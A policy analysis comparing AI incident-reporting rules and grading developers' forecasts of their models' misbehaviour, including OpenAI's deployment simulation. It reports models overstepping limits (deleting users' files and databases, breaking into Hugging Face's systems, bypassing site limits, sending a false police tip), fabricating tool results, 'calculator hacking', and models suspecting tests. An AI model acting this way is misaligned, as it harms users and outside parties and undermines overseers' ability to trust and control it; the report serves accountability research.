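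The two documents leave unclear whether developers must report incidents that happen before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, but the code commits signatories to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A developer whose unreleased model broke out of a test could argue that the episode was part of the excluded testing and that a voluntary code can't widen the law. The opposing argument is that the episode is no longer just testing once the model is inside another company's computers, and that the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. The second argument fits the purpose of incident reporting better, but the exclusion gives the developer a real defence, though a weaker one if the model is already on the market.

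An incident involving an unreleased model can contradict what the developer has said about its internal safeguards. It usually can't contradict the model's system card, which doesn't exist yet, but the card should take the incident into account when it is written. If developers could keep such incidents secret, officials would have no way to tell whether a reassuring card had left one out.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent external investigation after an incident, so an official might have to grade the developer's forecast using only the developer's account of what went wrong.

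### The American federal steps of October 2026

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, demanded that developers report their models' incidents "immediately" and repair the damage without delay. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process. The demand is broad, covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but it doesn't set a reporting deadline in hours.

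The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Under their guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes a significant action without being told to and thereby breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, as when a model files a form on a live government website instead of the practice copy. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies provide channels for reporting both.

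This definition would cover far more events than the state laws do, giving graders more to count. It excludes incidents caused primarily by an outsider's instructions, so grading a forecast about jailbreaks would require other evidence. The guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and a root-cause analysis. A grader could use all of these to decide disputed cases if the developer shared them. But the guidance covers only incidents and doesn't require a forecast to compare them with.

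Reports can also come long after an incident. Anthropic's model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, does not limit how long detection can take. The grader needs to know when each incident happened, because a forecast for July covers all of that month's incidents, even those the developer finds in September.

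Hoefer identifies a conflict in every reporting system: a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. It may describe what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Confidentiality can encourage candour, but it also stops outside graders from seeing the report. A compromise would be to keep the narrative confidential and publish the date, the model version, the type of harm and the amount of use.

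California could make a federal standard binding on developers that choose it. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rules if the guidance is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law. The October practices might not qualify, since reporting under them is voluntary.

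### How the rules compare

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | October 2026, voluntary |
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations | Same | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Advanced agents in training and evaluation |
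| Statement at release | Public report, with risk assessments from large developers | Same | Model report to the AI Office | None |
| What to report | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophes; some deception | Same | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure | Breaches of control and near misses |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code | None binding |
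| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Maximum fine for false statements | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for misleading answers to official requests | None |
| Public access to incident data | Anonymised totals from 2027 | Anonymised totals from 2028 | No routine publication | None required |
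| Can an official match incident to statement? | Only if the report names the model | Same, unless new rules require the name | Yes | No statement to match |

If the auditor found that the hypothetical file-editing assistant had made 190 deletions, nearly five times the number forecast, these rules would not bring the failed forecast to any authority's attention. None of the deletions would be reportable in California or New York, even if one had destroyed a small firm's accounts. In the EU, losing the accounts might count as serious harm to property, but most of the other deletions would not. The federal practices might treat a deletion without permission as a control incident during testing, but they don't cover customers' use of a finished product.

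The laws focus on disasters, which will produce few incidents to count. Forecasts about common failures are the easiest to grade, but the laws mostly leave those to the developer. Two additions would help more than higher fines: a model identifier shared by the risk statement and the incident report, and confidential quarterly usage figures for each model. Officials could then at least calculate rates for reported incidents. If they wanted enough cases to grade, they could also lower the reporting threshold for selected harms, such as lost data.

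### Company frameworks as promises

Before SB 53, a developer's safety framework was a voluntary promise. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the penalty for noncompliance is the same as for a false statement. New York will do the same. A developer could therefore bind itself by promising in its framework to publish a graded forecast for every frontier model within nine months of release. Missing that deadline could then violate state law. However, a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the threat of penalties gives developers a reason to promise little.

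The safety frameworks that companies had written by the end of 2025 promised little that a grader could use. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. Without one, even an accurate measurement of harm can't show that a company has exceeded the risk it was willing to accept.

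OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a more specific promise can weaken over time. The first version, from December 2023, called for a scorecard rating each model as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model was no higher than medium in any category. The full scorecard came out with the system card in August, after the public had used the model for nearly three months. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories and dropped the low and medium levels. It may have had good reasons for both changes, but they ended a series of ratings that outsiders could have followed from one model to the next.

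### Outside assessors and their right to publish

An assessor who works inside a company can see logs that the law doesn't require the company to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It said it could not veto their reports, although it had been able to veto METR's review of its February risk report. It can still require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

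In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These limits are reasonable for most research, but they could cause trouble in grading. Companies consider figures such as the amount of use confidential, but an assessor could publish the rate or the final score without the number of sessions. Delays are harder to handle, because a poor grade will attract little attention if it appears after the next model has replaced the old one. The agreement should therefore fix the publication date before release, and the assessor should say publicly if the company asks to postpone it. The agreement should also cover grading, since access to the logs doesn't help if the assessor's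 job is only to test the next model.

### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must also tell investors about matters that could significantly affect the business. Their filings are public, dated and subject to penalties for false statements, which makes them a possible source of both risk statements and incident reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 study of more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies, found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

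In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether AI incidents were disclosed in company filings. They preregistered their design and started with 1,389 events from the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026, of which 307 involved 21 US companies listed on American stock markets. For each of these events, they read the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of major events from the following 12 months. They then recorded the most specific disclosure they found: one that identified the incident itself, one that reported a directly related legal consequence, one that described the same kind of risk in general terms, or none.

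Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings. That doesn't mean the companies broke the law by omitting the rest, since a chatbot's harmful advice can be a disaster for one family without visibly affecting the accounts of a company with billions in revenue. The 12-month limit will also miss incidents that led to a lawsuit two years later. But a grader who relied on the filings would have missed nearly every incident in the sample and found many warnings too general to be proved wrong.

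Chincholikar and Chawla's results provide little evidence about developers whose shares were not yet publicly traded. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. If the listing goes ahead, researchers will be able to compare its regular reports to investors with its system cards and with the incidents it has disclosed elsewhere.

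## How well have developers forecast their own models' misbehaviour?

Developers can publish gradable forecasts without a law requiring them to. OpenAI has included numerical forecasts of misbehaviour in several system cards since March 2026, and its researchers have publicly graded one set. The idea of testing a developer's predictions is slightly older than these forecasts.

### An exam for developers

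Alan Chan proposed "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (April 2024). Someone runs a first set of tests on a model and gives the results to the developer, which then predicts how the model will do on a second set that the developer hasn't run. A judge compares the predictions with the results of the second set. Chan reasoned that a developer who can't predict how its model will do on new tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in public use either.

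His main example is a regulator that must approve risky models before release. The developer submits a model with its own test results. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs, describes them in detail, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run the tests. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed. If the developer is right only about half the time, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

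Half is the right baseline for guesswork only if the model passes about half the tests. Otherwise, always predicting the more common result would score higher, just as always forecasting "no tornado" beat Finley. Chan also suggests a better standard of comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it.

Chan had doubts about judging developers by how well they predict their own test results. A developer that isn't sure what its test results mean could run more tests, and if those went well, its failure to predict some of them might not matter. It may also be that nobody can predict test results well, in which case examining individual developers would reveal little. And if a regulator penalises underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates, developers will learn to overestimate. As remedies,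 Chan suggested grading the reasoning as well as the prediction, or looking for developers that consistently overestimate.

### How a deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation is closer to running more tests than to sitting Chan's exam. It requires no theory of why a model behaves as it does, only a large sample of realistic conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

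1. Pick recent conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grader for each, and count the cases. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
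5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

A grader is a set of instructions for a language model on what to flag. Keeping the graders fixed between steps 4 and 5 gives the forecast a clear resolution rule, but it doesn't make the graders accurate. If a grader misses most cases of some harm, it will probably miss them both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate.

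The simulation replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model over a longer exchange. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

Replaying real conversations helps because models rarely take them for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, forecasts based on conventional tests will be too optimistic.

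The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, API users, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

### The GPT-5.4 test

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content or poor handling of sensitive conversations, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They would count the outcomes over two weeks, starting seven days after release, and they registered three hypotheses:

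- The simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the series.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts based on "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test made of real prompts that had tripped up earlier models.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns.

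Challenging prompts produce far more failures than normal use does, so the researchers converted the test scores into forecasts. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores to their real failure rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. This was possible for only nine categories. Each line had only three points, and all three earlier models had perfect scores on extremism, so these forecasts were a fairly weak comparison.

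To test the first two hypotheses, the researchers subtracted the rival's likelihood penalty from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. They therefore calculated the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs (512 combinations for nine categories, just over a million for twenty). The p-value is the share of combinations that favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as support.

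The results come in three versions, because the researchers revised the forecasts in April and then corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

| Version | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
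| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The March forecasts supported neither comparison. Even their description as forecasts made before release is doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, the release date that the LessWrong forum post *the current sota model was released without safety evals* also gives. The measurement window opened on 12 March, which again puts the release seven days earlier, on the 5th. The filing thus seems to have come a day after release, though still six days before the first conversation that counted. (The forum post's complaint is that a more powerful version, GPT-5.4 Pro, came out the same day without a system card, leaving nothing to grade.)

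In April, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, keeping the same categories, window, hypotheses and scoring method. The window had closed more than three weeks earlier, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. If so, the April forecasts are a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

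The revision didn't improve every forecast. The system card's original forecast was that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the original was closer if the same grader produced all three figures.

Williams and colleagues had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the rival forecast look poor. Correcting that figure accounts for almost all of the change from a small average advantage for the simulation in April to a small disadvantage in the final version. They also fixed an error in the challenging-prompts forecasts, which made those forecasts a stronger rival. The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, but they say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after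 seeing the outcomes.

So the simulation never showed a reliable overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It may still have one, since twenty categories are a small sample and a few common failures dominate the average. But a developer couldn't have justified the simulation's cost by this result alone. The research paper discloses both the April revision and the failure to beat the old rates overall. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), mentions neither and presents the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered.

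### What the simulation got right

The simulation was better at predicting which way a rate would move. Among categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13, against 7 of 13 for challenging prompts. In a forum post, the researchers attribute this result to their GPT-5.4 study, but it pools three releases. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which they made the "forecasts" afterwards. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got 4 of 4 right and challenging prompts got 2 of 4.

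Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. That is a smaller advantage, but the extremism cases also show a weakness of difficult test sets, which stop being informative once models pass everything in them.

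The best and worst of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were far apart, as this selection shows. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
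| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The first row is the method's clearest success. Lies about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. A developer relying on GPT-5.2's rate would have had no warning of the increase. The simulation also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate more than doubled. That case isn't among the 13 above because the challenging-prompts comparison didn't cover it.

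Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

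Williams and colleagues put more weight on the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of those, but in only 3 of the other 9. Using the old rate amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories picked because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. Still, a developer most needs to know about large changes, and may accept some extra error elsewhere to be warned of them.

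The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour, so the third hypothesis held. The threshold for that hypothesis was 2.86 cases per 100,000 turns, or an average of 20 cases in the sample of roughly 700,000. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. A behaviour at the threshold rate has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance that any of them would appear too rarely to be caught was at most 5%.

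Everything depends on the assumption about the audit, and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers applied the audit to a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that it would have caught the one new misbehaviour known to have appeared in that period. That behaviour was fairly common, so it doesn't show that the audit can spot one that appears ten times in 700,000 turns. The threshold also permits a lot of harm in a popular product. A new behaviour just below it could occur more than 28,000 times in a billion turns. (OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so catastrophes need other methods.)

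### The calculator-hacking miss

The behaviour the audit found in GPT-5.1 is called calculator hacking. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then acts as though it had searched for information. The simulation forecast that the behaviour would be about six times rarer in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common.

The likelihood score shows how serious the miss was. In 700,000 turns, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 implies about 12 cases, GPT-5.2's rate implies 77, and the observed rate gives 246. With the Poisson penalty, λ − K ln λ, the two forecasts score:

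- Simulation: 12 − 246 ln 12 ≈ −599
- GPT-5.2's rate: 77 − 246 ln 77 ≈ −992

Lower scores are better, and the simulation's was about 390 higher, which means the observed count was roughly 10^170 times more probable at GPT-5.2's rate than at the forecast rate. That number isn't literally accurate, because it assumes that the cases are independent and that the rate is known exactly. But the gap is too large to be bad luck, so something was wrong with the simulation.

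Fabricated facts were a much more common failure than calculator hacking and hurt the simulation's score more. Even without calculator hacking, the simulation's total score would still have been slightly worse than that of GPT-5.2's rates.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start having different conversations once the new model is out. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues measured these two sources of error separately. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies from its own real conversations in the simulated environment, then compared them with its original replies. Any gap came from the environment, since the model and the conversations were the same. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour in old GPT-5.2 conversations with its simulated behaviour in its own, to isolate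 the effect of the change in conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating the replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and they say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new product. But they proposed it after seeing the errors, and only a later set of graded forecasts could confirm it.

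Changes in conversations still affect misbehaviour rates. In the median category, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may have caused part of this variation. In hindsight, the researchers think they should have used only the most recent conversations. Because rates vary from week to week, the choice of two-week window can affect a grader's result.

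Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the damage being forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, asking a third model to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated sessions. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the tool simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

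### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have access to its users' private conversations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, the public chats gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

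Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Without that reasoning, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell between about 11 times too low and 11 times too high. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. Most of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which those failures arise.

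An outsider could use WildChat to notice that a model is much worse than its predecessor at ordinary conversation, but couldn't grade the forecast, because the real rates are in the developer's logs. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of the models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. They concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the other companies can check whether the rates match what those companies' users encounter.

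### Forecasts in later system cards

Williams and colleagues argue in their forum post that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI's system cards have included forecasts more consistently than scorecards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two days after the researchers first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes. In it, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.4 with the model's real conversations but didn't grade the forecasts from the March card. OpenAI acknowledged "significant biases" in some estimates and called the method experimental. It forecast that GPT-5.5 would violate the harassment policy in about 56 of every 100,000 turns before other safeguards, and expected those safeguards to make the real rate lower. A grader would therefore have to count violations in all the model's replies, including those that users never saw.

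The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, should have reported how the GPT-5.5 forecasts turned out, but OpenAI wrote that changes to its simulation had made a fair check infeasible. Without that check, readers can't tell why the harassment forecast fell so sharply. It was 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the figure for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. Yet OpenAI also predicted that the two models would produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average, and harassment was not among the categories with a significant change, so the new model probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Either OpenAI had changed how it measured harassment, which would be harmless, or the April forecast had been several times too high. The published figures don't show which.

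OpenAI already had its April forecasts, and to check them against a sample of real GPT-5.5 use it needed only the April graders and rules for choosing conversations. If it had better graders by July, it could have run both sets on the same sample and published the ratio between their results. Step 5 of the method OpenAI's researchers had published three weeks earlier calls for the same thing.

The July card contains better information about the simulation's quality. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the simulated environment, so this is an easier test than a forecast made before release. OpenAI also reported changes as significant at a threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged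 categories could appear to change by chance. The result most in need of checking is that the simulation produced no calculator hacking, a behaviour whose rate it had underestimated 21-fold for GPT-5.4.

The closest that card comes to grading a forecast is for coding by OpenAI's own staff. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that its monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude". That is a success for the simulation, but without the predicted and observed figures, nobody else can score the forecast.

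The July forecasts also became harder to grade after OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August. *GPT 5 6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI ran the update's safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. A grader would have to separate conversations from before and after the update, and check that the forecast and the outcome used the same settings.

The safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September, contain no forecasts for ChatGPT and don't grade the July forecasts. OpenAI simulated only internal coding work. In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance if the flags are independent. An appendix added later that month reports 42 flags for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 50,319 tasks. OpenAI had increased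 the number of misbehaviour categories it tracked from 6 to 11, so readers can compare models within the card but can't safely compare these counts with July's.

In 9.6% of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning also showed that it suspected a test, a problem the method was supposed to avoid. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so open suspicion doesn't explain its better result. Unspoken suspicion might, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Comparing the forecast with Astra's real internal record would be the best way to find out.

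Other developers could do the same with their own conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to test how well public chats predict their models' real behaviour. To do that, a company would first have to measure its models' real misbehaviour rates, which are the figures a grader needs. Anthropic's risk ratings are verbal, so they provide no rate to compare with later use.

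## What do recent releases show when statements are set beside incidents?

OpenAI's simulation forecasts contain numbers, but outsiders rarely see the outcomes. With most releases, an incident becomes public instead, and anyone who wants to grade the developer must search its system card for a relevant sentence. Four questions make the comparison less arbitrary. Did the developer name the harm? Did it get the direction right, for example by predicting more of the harm than from the previous model? Did it state the size of the risk? And did the statement's scope (the models, users and safeguards it applied to) cover the incident?

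### Deleted files and GPT-5.6

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that the new models showed "a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent" in coding tasks, though "absolute rates remain low". It advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks. In an example from OpenAI's own staff, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. The model later acknowledged that some work might be lost.

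Six days after the card came out, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described complaints from three developers. Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't requested and deleted files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups. Bruno Lemos said it emptied the tables of a live database by running destructive tests on it. Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving the model full access to the computer.

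OpenAI has a good defence. It named the harm before the complaints appeared, published an example much like them, and told users how to reduce the danger. It was probably also right that the harm would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use found an increase, though the three complaints can't confirm it because nobody has counted the equivalent complaints about GPT-5.5.

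However, OpenAI never said what "low" meant, so three complaints from an unknown number of coding sessions can't show whether the word was accurate. OpenAI also based the warning on its own staff's sessions and cautioned that the results didn't directly measure safety outside the company. The warning in the card's summary isn't limited to staff sessions, so it covers the complaints. Shumer's choice of full access may affect who was to blame for his loss, but the warning doesn't exclude that mode.

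The card's data-destruction test, which checks whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes, was less useful as a warning. OpenAI reported that Sol "remains strong at avoiding data overwrites". Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance alone, and the two models tied on a combined measure that also required finishing the task. A combined measure can hide a decline in safety because a model that overwrites more often can still match an earlier model's score by finishing more of the tasks in which it overwrites nothing.

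In OpenAI's favour, GPT-5.6 nearly matched GPT-5.5 without the extra prompts to be careful that earlier models had needed. But the three complaints concern an unrequested cleanup, tests run on the wrong database and a command that erased most of a disk, not the overwriting of a user's recent edits. The warning about exceeding the user's intent pointed to the actual problem, while someone who read only the test result would have expected little change from GPT-5.5.

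### An intrusion by an unreleased model

OpenAI also wrote in the July card that GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in cybersecurity testing. OpenAI had reasonable evidence for this. In its own test, Sol spent days searching widely used, well-protected software for flaws and found promising ones, but never turned one into a complete working attack. The security firm Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of them, but none of the nine hardest.

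That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a fuller account published in August, describes a smaller role for Sol. Agents running an internal research model carried out the main intrusion. Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. All the agents ran with reduced safeguards.

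On a strict reading, the incident does not contradict OpenAI's statement. The statement was about Sol and Terra, and neither was the main attacker. Repeating an attack also falls short of carrying one out from start to finish. Finally, the statement reported on past tests and made no promise about later ones.

The reduced safeguards are a weaker defence. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is useful evidence about the released product, but a capability claim concerns what a model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI had switched some off to measure that. If Sol had led the intrusion, the claim would have failed even though the safeguards were reduced.

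The case against OpenAI starts with how readers would have understood the card. Most people who read in July that the company's newest models couldn't attack "hardened targets" would not have known that a stronger model was already running inside the company. They would have been surprised when OpenAI's technical report on the incident concluded that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" (quoted in Small, 2026).

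An internal team noticed in late May, six weeks before the card came out, that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and resumed the evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the people leading the July response didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen. The card's writers may not have known either, but somebody at OpenAI knew enough to raise the question, and a risk statement should reflect what the company knows.

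OpenAI also had no systems reading the reasoning of the agents in these evaluations, though it had them for most coding agents that its staff used. Its finding that misaligned actions were rare in internal coding therefore provided little evidence about the part of the company where the worst ones occurred.

OpenAI had named some of the behaviour involved. The card's alignment section mentions getting around security restrictions and describes Sol using credentials without authorisation. The cybersecurity safeguards were mainly meant to stop malicious users. Neither discussion directly covered an attack that models began on their own to cheat on a test.

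No system card covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A developer could cover such models with a company-wide forecast, such as the probability that any of its models, released or not, will gain unauthorised access to another organisation's systems within six months. The developer would have to specify in the resolution rule how to treat groups of agents. OpenAI's definition of Critical describes what "a model" can do, but these agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some ran different models.

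### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

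In the best-known case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to a local police department. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and quotes its message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

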